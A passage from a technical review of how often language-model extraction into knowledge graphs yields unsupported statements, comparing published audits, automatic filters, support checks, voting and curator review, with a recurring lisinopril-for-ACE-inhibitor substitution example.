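A much larger sample comes from DualGraph, a program that searches the web and writes research reports. It stores what it has found as a knowledge graph and uses gaps in the graph to decide what to search for next. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Graphs*, analysed all 6,014 triples that the program extracted at an early stage of its work on 100 research questions. They classed 2.40% as anomalous:

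- 1.48% (about 89 triples) were "loosely relevant", meaning that the relation was connected to the evidence but not directly stated there.
- 0.65% (about 39) had no basis in the evidence.
- 0.27% (about 16) distorted the direction or meaning of the relation.

Shi and colleagues write that "we analyzed" the triples but do not say whether people or a language model judged them, so it is unclear whether this was a manual audit. Five human annotators appear elsewhere in the paper, but they reviewed scores that a language model had given to finished reports.

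The comparison also used condensed versions of the web pages rather than the pages themselves. A language model first reduces each page to a summary and selected passages, from which the program extracts triples. If the summary is wrong, a triple can match it and still have no support on the web page, and the 0.65% does not include such errors.

The number of unsupported triples among the 6,014 depends on how the loosely relevant ones are classified. A careful reader could infer some of them from the evidence, which would make them supported, but not others. If the reported categories are accurate, the unsupported share is between 0.92% (inventions and distortions only) and 2.40% (with all loosely relevant triples included). The lisinopril statement would fit the loosely relevant category well, because it is related to the title but not stated in it.

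Shi and colleagues argue that loosely relevant triples do little harm because later searches often confirm them. Such confirmation is evidence that a triple is true, but it does not correct the original citation. When DualGraph finds a relation again, it adds the new evidence to what is already on record, so a page that never supported the triple can remain cited beside one that does.

Later evidence can also correct a triple. In one case, the program recorded that misrepresentation of LGBTQ+ people in Middle Eastern and North African media worsens legal barriers for transgender people. After another search, it recorded instead that the misrepresentation results from those barriers. Only 7 of the 6,014 triples were both anomalous and used to guide a search before the program corrected them. That is reassuring for a program that revises its graph as it works, but less so for the many knowledge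 bases in which a statement is stored once, with no search for further evidence.

### Drug leaflets, clinical trials and assessment reports

Medical documents are a better test of extraction for permanent storage. Sengupta, Selby and colleagues (2025), in *Medaka*, used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to extract side effects, ingredients, warnings and other details from about 13,000 Irish drug leaflets. They ran the model five times on each leaflet and kept a triple only if it appeared in at least three runs.

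The team then checked 3,549 triples from 100 leaflets by hand. It marked 3,427 as correct (96.6%), 88 as partly correct (2.5%) and 34 as incorrect (1.0%). One partly correct triple lists iron as an inactive ingredient of the painkiller OxyNorm, where the leaflet lists iron oxide. Abolhasani and colleagues would probably have called this a distortion, because dropping "oxide" changes the substance, though someone who saw "iron" as a vaguer term might have chosen "over-generalized".

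The finished graph has 466,359 triples, so if the sample is representative, even these low rates mean that about 4,500 triples are incorrect and another 11,600 are only partly correct. The model also missed 79 of 619 relations in ten leaflets that the team searched for omissions.

Leaflets suit extraction because they follow a standard format and usually contain the details the schema requires. Voting across the five runs also helps by removing mistakes the model makes only occasionally, but it does not remove mistakes the model makes every time, such as always replacing a drug class with its best-known drug. Sengupta and colleagues report no error rate before the vote, so how much voting helps is unknown.

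Extracting data from clinical trials is harder. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026) gave 36 papers on sepsis treatment to ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all current in mid-2024. In each session, a model had to fill 504 cells with background details, such as a study's design and participants, and 208 cells with outcomes, such as deaths. Two reviewers compared the results with data that people had extracted for a treatment guideline, and returned to the papers when they found mistakes in the human-extracted data. A third reviewer settled disagreements.

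Over three sessions, Claude 3 Sonnet made no error in an average of 80.7% of the outcome cells, compared with 27.8% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the first session, 136 of Gemini's 143 errors on outcomes were omissions and only one was a fabrication, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a model invents things.

Oami and colleagues distinguish fabricated data from incorrect data, such as a number from the wrong treatment group or time point. Both produce unsupported statements. For example, if a paper gives the number of deaths after 90 days and a model enters it as the number after 28 days, the paper doesn't support the stored statement, even though it contains the number.

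The published percentages for fabrication are shares of the errors, not of all cells. In the first session, 6.5% of Claude's errors on outcomes were fabrications, which was 2 of 208 cells, or 1.0%. The reviewers also counted a background cell as free of error if at least about 80% of its information was correct, so a cell could pass with an unsupported detail in it.

*Text mining methods for automated data extraction from health technology assessment reports* (Versteeg, De Bruin and colleagues, 2026) compares data extracted by Claude 3 Opus with data extracted by hand. The model extracted 14 items from each of 50 reports by the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which help a health service decide whether to pay for a medicine. One researcher had extracted the same items and discussed doubtful cases with a colleague. The reports contained 60 pairs of a medicine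 and a condition it treats. The model found 59 of them and added three others.

The team reports no hallucinated pairs. It called an extra pair hallucinated only if nothing in the report could explain it, and some passage explained each of the three extra pairs. By this rule, the lisinopril statement might not count as a hallucination either, because the mention of ACE inhibitors explains it. When the team reran the extraction, two of the three extra pairs disappeared and a new one appeared, so audit results from one run may not apply to the next.

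The model did much worse at recording a report's conclusion. For each pair, it classified whether the medicine worked better than existing treatment, and it agreed with the human reader 73% of the time. In most disagreements, the model recorded a positive result where the reader had recorded a negative or uncertain one. These records attribute to NICE a conclusion it did not reach. They contain no invented names, but they could mislead a policymaker more than a wrong name would.

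The model identified the comparator, the treatment against which NICE judged the medicine, in 72% of cases. It often added treatments that the report mentioned but NICE did not consider the most relevant. In other cases it wrote "standard of care", which was not false but was too general, because the report specified a treatment such as chemotherapy.

### Comparing the rates

The table separates inventions from other faults and excludes omissions. The figures for trial data come from the first session with the ordinary prompt.

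| Audit and model | What the judges assessed | Number | Invented | Other faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, ChatGPT | Explanations of correct relations | about 30 | about 3 (10%) | not counted |
| Abolhasani and colleagues, GPT-5, passed checks | Parts of triples | 96 | 0 | 8 (8.3%) |
| The same, failed checks | Parts of triples | 96 | 4 (4.2%) | 15 (15.6%) |
| Shi and colleagues, GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 | Triples | 6,014 | 39 (0.65%) | 105 (1.7%) |
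| Sengupta and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B | Triples | 3,549 | not separated | 122 (3.4%) |
| Oami and colleagues, ChatGPT-4o | Background cells | 504 | 2 (0.4%) | 21 (4.2%) |
| The same, Claude 3 Sonnet | Background cells | 504 | 1 (0.2%) | 17 (3.4%) |
| The same, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Background cells | 504 | 11 (2.2%) | 26 (5.2%) |
| The same, ChatGPT-4o | Outcome cells | 208 | 2 (1.0%) | 11 (5.3%) |
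| The same, Claude 3 Sonnet | Outcome cells | 208 | 2 (1.0%) | 1 (0.5%) |
| The same, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Outcome cells | 208 | 1 (0.5%) | 5 (2.4%) |
| Versteeg and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus | Pairs of medicine and condition | 62 | 0 | 3 (4.8%) |

Averaging the "Invented" column would be meaningless, partly because the studies count different units. Abolhasani and colleagues would count one lisinopril statement as one fault among three parts, while Sengupta and colleagues would count it as one faulty triple. Oami and colleagues might not have counted it at all if it appeared in a long background cell that was otherwise correct.

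The texts also differ in difficulty. A leaflet lists side effects under a heading, whereas a trial report may give several death rates for different groups and dates. None of these audits used clinical notes, in which doctors abbreviate heavily and often leave out what a colleague would already know. An extractor has to infer more of the meaning in such notes, so error rates from leaflets may be a poor guide to error rates from notes.

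A hallucination rate can change several-fold depending on how strictly auditors treat facts that the source only implies. *Trial Files*, a system that summarises clinical trials for doctors, defines a hallucination as "any fabricated, incorrect, or unsupported statement". Under that definition, DualGraph's hallucination rate could be as high as 2.40% instead of 0.65%.

Reviewers disagree even when they use the same definition. The two reviewers of the sepsis data agreed on whether a cell contained an error in 75.8% to 95.9% of cases, depending on the model and the type of data. When the true rate of invention is around 1%, this much disagreement can easily double or halve the measured rate.

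Automatic scores are even harder to compare with these rates. In *Monitoring Transformative Technological Convergence Through LLM-Extracted Semantic Entity Triple Graphs*, a spelling-based test for hallucinations flagged 7.2% of the triples that people had written by hand, mainly because the annotators had changed the forms of words. That figure is higher than the rates for most of the models in the table, but it does not measure how often the annotators invented information.

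Finally, the teams sampled differently. Half of the TRACE-KG sample came from failed checks, which were only about 9% of all checks. Pooling the groups gives 4 inventions in 192 parts, or 2.1%, but weighting each group by its share of the checks gives 0.4%. Sengupta and colleagues measured errors after their vote had removed some, and Shi and colleagues measured them before DualGraph made its later corrections.

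### Whether misreading is the larger problem

Abolhasani and colleagues conclude that hallucination is not their system's main type of failure. Caufield and colleagues similarly attribute most of SPIRES's errors to misread relations. Most of the counts are consistent with these conclusions. For example, ChatGPT-4o filled 21 background cells with incorrect data and 2 with fabricated data.

Misreading was not clearly more common than invention in every case. DualGraph's triples included 39 inventions and 16 misreadings, so misreadings were more common only if they also made up at least 24 of the 89 loosely relevant triples. Claude 3 Sonnet's outcome cells contained two fabrications and one incorrect value, too few to show which type of error was more common.

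The rates are also low because the model had the document, and the document usually contained an answer. In *Using LLM-generated tools to extract information about reporting statistical software*, researchers gave four free chatbots only the database identifiers of five articles and asked which statistical software each article had used. Two of the articles were narrative reviews that used none, yet six of the eight answers about them named a program, sometimes with a version number. If the chatbots never opened the articles, they were recalling or guessing rather than extracting, but a user would see the same kind of answer.

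Rates also rise when the document lacks the information a field asks for, as in Usman's forms about replies that nobody had seen. Unsupported statements also occur when facts are extracted from a model's description of an image. Abolhasani and colleagues had a model describe the figures, tables and equations in an engineering standard, and TRACE-KG then extracted 47 facts from the descriptions. On manual inspection, 5 of the 47 (11%) were not supported by the original figure, table or equation.

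This evidence suggests that about 1% of statements extracted from ordinary text that contains the answer are invented, give or take a factor of a few. The review *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* gives a similar figure of about 2.5% for single models extracting data from studies. Stronger models have since replaced all those in the table, but they can also recall more drug names, so some kinds of error may not have become rarer.

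The overall rate of unsupported statements can be low even if a model often makes over-specific substitutions, because it can make them only where the source uses a general term, and most statements come from sources that don't. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 triples come from sentences about a drug class, and the model replaces the class with a single drug in 5 of them. The substitutions would affect 0.5% of all triples, but 10% of those where the model could make this error. To measure the second rate, auditors would have to note which source sentences use a general term and report substitutions as a share of the triples extracted from them.

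## Tests of automatic checks before storage

Nobody can compare millions of statements with their sources by hand, so developers put automatic checks between the extractor and the database. Some checks are programs that apply fixed rules, and others are language models that reread each statement.

A check can let an unsupported statement through, and it can reject a supported one. Let q be the share of statements that are unsupported before the check, r the share of those that the check rejects, and s the share of supported statements that it keeps. Then:

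Unsupported share after the check = q(1 − r) / [q(1 − r) + (1 − q)s]

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 statements are unsupported, and that a check rejects 80% of the unsupported statements and keeps 90% of the supported ones. The check leaves 2 unsupported statements among 893, which cuts the unsupported share from 1% to about 0.2%, but it discards 99 supported statements to catch 8 unsupported ones. When unsupported statements are rare, most of the statements a check rejects will be supported unless the check is very accurate, so a rise in precision alone is not enough to justify using it.

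### Linking names to an ontology

Entity linking works as a check because a name with no entry in the ontology may be an invention. It also prevents a model from making up identifiers. Caufield and colleagues tested this with 100 random terms from each of three ontologies. Using GPT-3.5-turbo, their system SPIRES returned the correct identifier for 98 of the Gene Ontology terms, compared with 3 when the model had to supply the identifiers itself. SPIRES was also correct for all 100 mouse anatomy terms and 97 of the 100 disease terms.

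With the newer GPT-4-turbo, SPIRES still got 97 of the Gene Ontology terms right but only 18 of the disease terms. A lookup depends on the name it receives, and in some of these cases the model had altered the name, for example by shortening a susceptibility to skin damage to "skin damage". Developers therefore need to repeat such tests whenever they change the model, even if the linking software stays the same.

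The test was also easier than ordinary linking because the terms were the ontologies' own labels, whereas authors use many other names. Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications*, used different methods for different kinds of name. Names of climate models had to match as text, since ACCESS-ESM1 and ACCESS-ESM1.5 are different models. For looser terms, such as weather phenomena, software converted each name into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared it with the entries already in the graph. If the similarity was at least 0.80, the software linked the name. If it was between 0.55 and 0.80, a language model chose from the closest candidates or answered that none matched.

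To set these thresholds, the team had a language model review a sample of the closest matches. The model accepted 93% of those with a similarity between 0.80 and 0.85, so it judged about 7% of the weakest automatic links to be wrong. Linking was the last step, so no check compared the linked entry with the paper. If such a system linked "ACE inhibitor" to the entry for lisinopril, the error would enter the database. Developers can avoid this by checking the linked entry's name against the source after linking.

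### Three filters on climate-science papers

Acharya and colleagues also ran the most detailed of these tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro read 2,000 papers and extracted 39,964 triples. For each one it gave the types of the subject and object and quoted a supporting paragraph. The triples then went through three filters:

- **Ontology rule:** a program checks that the two types and the relation form one of 35 permitted combinations. Further rules reject values of the wrong kind, such as a resolution of "100 km" entered as a physical feature of a model.
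- **Quotation match:** a program searches the paper for the quoted paragraph and allows small differences in wording.
- **Support check:** Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the paragraph and the triple and answers "valid" or "invalid".

Gemini 2.5 Flash also served as the judge, using a different prompt to rate every triple as correct or incorrect. The team stored each filter's result for every triple, so it could calculate which triples any combination of filters would have kept.

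| Filters applied | Triples kept | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39,964 | 94.05% |
| Ontology rule | 28,914 | 94.29% |
| Quotation match | 38,386 | 94.38% |
| Support check | 32,436 | 98.86% |
| Ontology rule and quotation match | 27,900 | 94.72% |
| Ontology rule and support check | 24,172 | 98.96% |
| Quotation match and support check | 31,095 | 98.88% |
| All three | 23,327 | 98.96% |

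The support check alone accounts for 4.81 of the 4.91 percentage points gained. It cost about $3 for 27,900 triples, compared with about $400 for the extraction.

The gain had a drawback, which is clearer from what each filter removed when the team applied them in order. The numbers of incorrect triples below are calculated from the published totals.

| Filter | Removed | Judged correct | Judged incorrect |
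|---|---|---|---|
| Ontology rule | 11,050 | 10,326 (93.4%) | 724 |
| Quotation match | 1,014 | 835 (82.3%) | 179 |
| Support check | 4,573 | 3,342 (73.1%) | 1,231 |

Altogether, the filters discarded 14,503 triples that the judge rated correct and about 2,100 that it rated incorrect.

### What schema and type rules catch

Of the triples the ontology rule removed, 93.4% were correct, almost the same as the 94.05% for all triples. Whether a triple fitted the ontology therefore had very little to do with whether the paper supported it. For example, one paper stated that the climate model MRI-CGCM3 produces a wind variable, but the rule rejected the triple because the ontology allows only a component of a model to produce a variable.

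Acharya and colleagues say that the rule is meant to keep the graph consistent, not to correct errors. This is reasonable, since a triple that does not fit the schema is of little use to a program that queries by type. But the rule accounted for 71% of the correct triples lost, and a team that wanted to keep those triples would have to extend its ontology.

Type rules catch reversed relations, such as a component listed as having a climate model, but only when the subject and object have different types. They cannot detect a reversal of "gene A regulates gene B", because both are genes.

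### Matching the quotation to the document

A quotation match tests whether the model invented its evidence. Acharya and colleagues scored the similarity of each quotation to the paper from 0 to 100. In a separate analysis, 7.7% of quotations failed at a threshold of 80 and 6.1% at a threshold of 70. Most of the failures described tables or figures, which Gemini and the software that converted the papers to text had rendered differently. Without those, the rates were 1.4% and 0.6%. (In the main run, the filter on its own rejected 3.9% of the triples. The paper doesn't explain the difference.)

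The model rarely made up a passage, and many of the rejected quotations were probably faithful readings of a table. Counting all the rejected quotations (7.7%) as hallucinations would overstate the rate of hallucination at least fivefold.

Allowing small differences between a quotation and its source can let an over-specific substitution through. If a model quoted the title of the two-patient report but replaced "angiotensin-converting enzyme inhibitor" with "lisinopril", the altered title would still score about 86 on a common measure of similarity (twice the number of matching characters, divided by the total length of both texts), so it would pass at a threshold of 80. The support check would then find lisinopril in the quoted title and accept the triple.

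Such alterations are more likely in the climate system because its model is prompted to replace words like "it" and "this model" in the quoted paragraph with full names. If the model inserts the wrong name, the quotation may still match the document, and the altered paragraph will appear to support the error. A safer design would use the quotation only to find the passage, then check the claim against the document's original text.

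*Faithful and Complete LLM-Assisted Automated Construction of Hierarchical Hardware Knowledge Graphs* (Qiao and Dick, 2026) describes a system that splits a hardware datasheet into pieces, extracts properties from one piece at a time, and records which piece each property came from instead of quoting evidence. Qiao and Dick compared it with a single prompt that processed the whole datasheet and had to quote its evidence exactly. A language model then judged whether each property was faithful, meaning that its own reference supported it. Support from another page of the datasheet did not count. The model judged 98.8% of the properties from the piece-by-piece system faithful, compared with 76.1% from the single prompt.

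The gap overstates the difference in how well the two methods read the datasheet. The single prompt lost credit whenever it copied a quotation inexactly, while the piece-by-piece system did not have to copy anything. Its reference was also a whole piece of the datasheet, which is more likely than a short quotation to contain the necessary support. These are still real advantages for a database.

A genuine quotation can still fail to support the statement it is attached to. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 models 222 medical questions, gave them sections of clinical guidelines, and told them to attach an exact quotation to every claim. The task was question answering, but extraction with evidence spans has the same requirement. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, yet the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them.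 For GPT-5.4, the figures were 98.3% and 75.6%.

Nearly all the remaining claims had partial support, and many of the missing details were elsewhere in the guidelines. When Zhang and colleagues searched the sections again for better quotations, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. Looking for a longer or better passage is therefore worthwhile before deleting a statement that fails a support check.

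### Testing the quotation against the statement

A support check decides whether the statement follows from the quotation. An entailment model, a classifier trained for this task, labels the statement as implied by the quotation, contradicted by it, or neither. A general language model can do the same with a suitable prompt.

The correct label for the lisinopril statement is "neither", but this label is hard to assign reliably. *DeepSciVerify* (2026) reports results for two verifiers that compared scientific claims with the abstracts of the cited papers. One recognised 81% of the cases in which the abstract did not contain enough information, but only 62% of the claims that the abstract supported. The other recognised 81% of the supported claims, but only 56% of the cases without enough information.

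If 10 of 1,000 statements lacked support in this way, the stricter verifier would catch about 8 of them and discard about 376 supported statements. The more lenient one would catch about 6 and discard about 188. An extraction system would probably lose fewer supported statements, because most extracted triples are easier to check than claims that scientists make about cited papers, but the stricter verifier would still catch more unsupported statements and discard more supported ones.

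In *Reasoning vs. Critic-Based Verification for Biomedical Relation Extraction with Large Language Models*, Assi, Karabadji and colleagues (2026) tested a support check on 75 abstracts from BioRED, a dataset of biomedical relations. People had already marked the entities, and a model extracted the relations between them. The same model then received a second prompt, the critic, with instructions to check whether the text explicitly supported each relation and to look for negation, speculation and reversed direction. The system kept only the relations the critic labelled "correct".

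The table gives the number of relations before and after the critic is applied. The paper reports either the number of false positives or the percentage by which they fell, and the number of correct relations can be calculated from the precision.

| Model | False positives | Correct relations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 95 → 7 | 47 → 20 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet with extended thinking | 31 → 11 | 39 → 22 |
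| Llama-3.2, no worked example | 1,089 → 452 | about 57 → 39 |
| Llama-3.2, one worked example | 395 → 234 | about 59 → 52 |

The critic raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's precision from 33.1% to 74.1%, which Assi and colleagues present as competitive with specially trained systems. But it also discarded 27 of the model's 47 correct relations, which would have reduced recall from an already low 7.4% to about 3%. The critic made little difference to Gemini 3 Pro's results, removing about 11% of the false positives and 5% of the correct relations.

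The paper gives 18.2% as Llama-3.2's precision after the critic in one table, but as its precision before the critic in another. Many of the false positives were relations that the text supported but the model had labelled differently from the reference answers, so the critic may have discarded more supported relations than the table shows.

The critic correctly rejected "metformin treats patients", extracted from a sentence saying that metformin is not recommended for certain patients. It also correctly rejected a relation that named a particular statin when the text discussed statins as a class, which is the same kind of error as the lisinopril one. It wrongly rejected some relations when a long phrase separated the drug from the verb.

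Assi and colleagues do not say how many such cases there were or how many the critic missed. The specific statin was absent from the "immediate context", but the model was instructed to use only entities marked in the abstract. If it followed that instruction, the drug's name appeared elsewhere in the abstract, and the substitution may have been easier to make than one that relied on background knowledge.

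Other tests of support checks also show gains, with less detail about the losses. *ODKE+* (Khorshidi, Nikfarjam and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Apple uses to extract facts from web pages, mainly Wikipedia. A second language model answers yes or no to whether the page supports each fact, and this check cut hallucinated extractions by 35%. The climate system's support check removed 84% of the incorrect triples that reached it, but the model that did the filtering also judged which triples were incorrect.

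In *Extracting OPQRST in Electronic Health Records using Large Language Models with Reasoning* (2025), having the model verify its own answer raised F1 from 0.86 to 0.94 for one field, symptom onset. *VERGE* (2026), which looks for symptoms of bowel cancer in clinical notes, checks both symptoms reported as present and those reported as absent. When the extractor reports that a symptom is absent, the system searches the note for evidence that it is present, so it can recover missed facts, which a filter that only deletes cannot do.

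### One model as filter and judge

The climate study's figure of 98.96% comes from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same model that filtered the triples. If the model tends to accept a certain kind of unsupported triple, it will let those triples through the filter and then rate them correct. *TRIAGE* (TahmasebiMoradi, Schott and Royer, 2026) raises a similar concern about evaluations in which the judge and the system belong to the same model family, since a model may favour its own output.

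Human labels resolve much of this objection. Three annotators with doctorates in related fields labelled 1,000 triples from the extractor's unfiltered output. Of the 631 triples that passed all three filters, at least two annotators accepted 625 (99.0%). The 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 0.4% to 2.1%. The study's agreement statistics imply that the annotators accepted roughly 94% of the unfiltered triples, so by human judgement too, the filters improved the output by about five percentage points.

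The human labels give less support to the filter's rejections. Acharya and colleagues report that the annotators accepted 79% of the triples that the support check rejected. They also report that Gemini agreed with the human majority on 97.7% of the 1,000 triples, and conclude that it can stand in for human validators. In the full run, the support check removed 11.4% of all the triples, which would be about 114 in a sample of 1,000. If the annotators accepted 79% of those, they disagreed with the filter on about 90 triples, so agreement could not exceed about 91%. The 97.7% therefore seems to describe Gemini with the judge's prompt, not with the filter's.

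It is also unclear how strict the annotators were. Their instructions were to read the quoted paragraph and not to infer unstated facts. In the paper's example of a wrongly rejected triple, the climate model FIO-ESM v2.0 has the land component CLM4.0, but the quoted paragraph does not name FIO-ESM. According to the paper, annotators "who read the surrounding paper" accepted the triple, which is supported by the source paper but not by its evidence span. If the annotators often looked beyond the quotation, some of the filter's apparent mistakes were correct rejections of inadequate quotations. If they did not look beyond it, they could not have noticed a quotation that the extractor had altered.

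### Repeating the extraction and voting

Another check, which needs no second prompt, is to repeat the extraction and take a vote. The Irish drug leaflet project, for example, kept triples that appeared in at least three of five runs.

If the model makes a certain mistake with probability p in each run, independently of the other runs, the chance that the mistake survives is:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

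In the earlier invented example, the model wrote "atorvastatin" for "statin" 6% of the time. Voting would reduce that to 0.2%. But if the model made the substitution 90% of the time, voting would raise the rate to 99%.

The software must also decide when two outputs are the same. *Noise or Nuance* (2025) found that a language model did this better than a simple counting program, because it could recognise that "NYC" and "New York City" are the same place. The same flexibility could lead a model to combine the votes for "ACE inhibitor" and "lisinopril" and keep the wrong name.

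Running a verifier several times, instead of the extractor, can catch more errors. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), a verifier compared the claims in medical answers with the guidelines. A single run caught 35.6% to 41.2% of the true hallucinations, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%. Three independent runs that each caught 38% would together catch about 76% (1 − 0.62³), so the verifier seems to have missed different errors each time.

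Pooling the runs also combines their false alarms. The researchers manually audited 606 claims that the verifier had rejected and found that 284 (47%) were hallucinations and 235 (39%) were the verifier's own mistakes. The rest differed from the guideline because they came from another source or another version of the guideline. This verifier would be useful for choosing which claims a person should read, but not for deleting claims automatically.

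### Looking the statement up elsewhere

Some systems look for the same statement in other documents or databases. In Apple's system, a component takes the facts that pass the support check, combines equivalent values and ranks them, partly by how many sources contain each one. Khorshidi and colleagues report that this raised precision from 91% to 98.8%. They describe precision as factual accuracy, so the figure measures how often the stored facts are true, not how often the credited page supports them.

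Agreement with a human-made database has the same limitation. Acharya and colleagues compared their output with a public catalogue in which climate scientists tag their own papers by ticking boxes for the models, experiments and other items involved. For 139 papers, only 50.78% of these labels appeared in the text. The labels may well be right, since the scientists chose them for their own papers, and some may appear in different words. But a reader could not find many of them in the paper. A check that accepted every triple matching the catalogue could approve many true but unsupported statements.

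Counting the sources that make a claim can be a misleading test of its truth, because many documents copy one another. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested language models on false claims about invented people, along with news reports that repeated the claims. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims when given one report and 71% when given three copies of the same report. Phi-4's acceptance rate rose from 21% to 90%, and Gemini Flash accepted 93% after a single report.

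Asking a language model whether a statement is true, without showing it the source, takes less work than looking the statement up. *Less is More* (2025) uses a filter like this, in which a model scores each triple for reliability from the subject, relation and object alone. Such a filter can draw only on what the model learned in training. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida, 2025), GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote false sentences and was then tested on detecting them. It detected 21.9% when it answered immediately and 58.2% when it reasoned step by step. It did better on well-known subjects, detecting more than 80% of the false sentences about geography and companies but less than 40% of those about people and entertainment. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, but newer ones would also have difficulty judging a finding published after their training.

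*GraphMERT* (2025) reports the share of triples that the source text supports and, separately, the share that a language model without access to the text rates as valid medical statements. A true but unsupported statement would lower the first score but not the second.

### The lisinopril statement, check by check

The triple (lisinopril, induces, angio-oedema), with the title about ACE inhibitors as its evidence, would get through almost all of these checks.

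| Check | What it compares | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Entity linking | The name with an ontology | Passes, because lisinopril is a real drug with its own entry |
| Schema and type rules | The types with the permitted combinations | Passes, because a chemical can induce a disease |
| Quotation match | The quotation with the document | Passes, because the title is genuine |
| Voting | The output with other runs | Passes if the model makes the substitution in most runs |
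| Lookup | The statement with other papers or databases | Passes, because other papers report the same side effect |
| Language model without the source | The statement with what the model remembers | Passes, because the statement is true |
| Support check | The quotation with the statement | Should fail, because the title does not name lisinopril |

When SPIRES produced the error, it already linked terms to identifiers and checked that those identifiers were permitted. Adding a quotation match and a lookup would have made the record look better documented without correcting the error.

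*Text2KGBench* checks support crudely, by searching for missing names. This search would also flag the statement if it covered only the title.

### Checks that accept plausible claims

Even a support check may accept the lisinopril statement if its prompt allows background knowledge. The climate system's filter counts a triple as valid if the paragraph states or clearly implies it. Under its prompt, the subject or object need not appear word for word, and the model may use "domain knowledge" to resolve abbreviations and implicit mentions. This is sensible because climate papers are full of abbreviations, but a model could treat "ACE inhibitor" as an implicit mention of lisinopril, just as it might treat "a CMIP6 model" as a mention of CESM2, one of many climate models in that international project.

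The judge's prompt also tells the model to use its own knowledge to fit the subject or object into the paragraph. The judge could therefore have rated triples with over-specific substitutions as correct. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that such validators may accept plausible relations that the text does not state. Their human labels suggest that this was uncommon in their data, but they did not count substitutions separately.

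Other prompts are stricter. *EMERGE* (2025), a benchmark for updating knowledge graphs, lets the model use common sense but "not knowledge that cannot be inferred from the text above". The critic that rejected the particular statin had to find explicit support. Stricter wording can also lead a model to reject correct relations, as the critic did, though no study has tested the two kinds of prompt on the same triples.

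An instruction also does not guarantee that the model will set its knowledge aside. In *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026), two language models decided whether to accept new claims, and the prompt told them that any source provided was correct. When a source was provided, they accepted 99% and 65% of true claims about new subjects, but only 30% and 40% of true claims that updated an existing belief. A support check with this bias would reject a paper's most surprising results. It could also too readily accept a familiar claim, such as one about lisinopril, although the study did not test that.

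An ontology could help detect over-specific substitutions, though none of these systems uses one this way. If the name in a statement is missing from the quotation, a program can look up broader terms for it in the ontology. For lisinopril, it would find "angiotensin-converting enzyme inhibitor", which appears in the title, and could flag the statement as a probable over-specific substitution. An abbreviation would not trigger the flag if the ontology listed it as a synonym. For flagged statements, the program could suggest the broader term instead, so that the database keeps the fact that the paper reports. A reviewer would still have to decide whether the paper means some members of the class or all of them.

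## Working knowledge bases: human review, source records and the cost of errors

The leading biological databases require approval from a curator, an expert who reads papers and decides what to store, for anything a model extracts. Curators are the last people who can catch errors like the lisinopril statement, which would pass nearly every automatic check. Whether they catch them depends partly on how much of the source they read.

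### From abstract to approved treatment

Information about treatments for rare diseases is often scattered across case reports. The Medical Action Ontology (MAxO) gives standard names and identifiers to treatments and other clinical actions, and a companion dataset records which action helps with which symptom of which disease. One entry records that copper-binding drugs prevent cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) in Wilson disease, which causes copper to build up in the body. The entry includes the disease because doctors would not give these drugs for cirrhosis caused by hepatitis C.

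Niyonkuru, Caufield and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging generative AI to assist biocuration of medical actions for rare disease*, describe AutoMAxO, a system that proposes new entries for this dataset:

1. A program downloads titles and abstracts about a disease from PubMed, an index of medical papers.
2. SPIRES, the system that produced the lisinopril error, prompts GPT-4 to extract a medical action, a relation such as "treats" or "prevents", a symptom, a disease and any chemical involved.
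3. Software links each name to an ontology. If it finds no exact match, it looks for a similar term, so "allogeneic bone marrow transplantation" (from a donor) becomes "bone marrow transplantation".
4. The system groups matching candidates and ranks them by how often they occur.
5. Curators work through the candidates in a table and accept, correct or reject them. The results file also contains PubMed identifiers and the text excerpts behind each candidate.

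Three curators reviewed the candidates, and a physician on the team gave final approval. The team could not recruit a second physician, so it could not measure how often two physicians would agree.

The trial covered 37 rare genetic diseases and 6,299 abstracts. The system produced 15,676 candidates, of which the curators accepted 958, or 6.1%.

The other 94% failed for several reasons, not only hallucination. Curators rejected some candidates for wrong relations or misidentified terms, and others because they came from studies of mice, concerned molecular biology instead of treatment, or duplicated existing terms. The paper doesn't say how many were rejected for each reason. Many candidates also failed at linking, since software matched only 12% of the proposed treatments and 24% of the symptoms to an ontology term. The acceptance rate therefore measures how much of the output was new and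 usable, not how much was unsupported.

Niyonkuru and colleagues believe that AutoMAxO speeds up curation, but they did not measure the time saved. Earlier manual projects, which differed in scope and resources, had produced 438 entries in five years. With AutoMAxO, generating and reviewing the candidates took one to two hours per disease. Over 37 diseases that is 37 to 74 hours, or 8.5 to 17 seconds per candidate. Curators could dismiss many candidates at a glance, and the grouping helped, but they cannot have read an abstract for each one.

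A curator can accept a candidate with a single click if the software has linked all its names to ontology terms, but otherwise has to search for the right terms. An over-specific substitution would usually need only the click, because most drugs have their own entry in some ontology.

### Treatments recorded as classes

Many of the accepted entries name a class of treatment. The published example for Dravet syndrome, a severe childhood epilepsy, is that "anticonvulsant agent therapy" prevents seizures. The example for alkaptonuria, in which an acid builds up in the body, is that "pharmacotherapy" (the use of any drug) treats the raised acid level.

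If an abstract reports only that anticonvulsants reduced seizures, the correct entry names the class. But a reader could take that entry to mean that every anticonvulsant helps, which would be dangerous in Dravet syndrome because some, including carbamazepine and lamotrigine, can make the seizures worse. An accurate entry therefore keeps the source's level of generality and shows whether the claim covers some or all members of the class.

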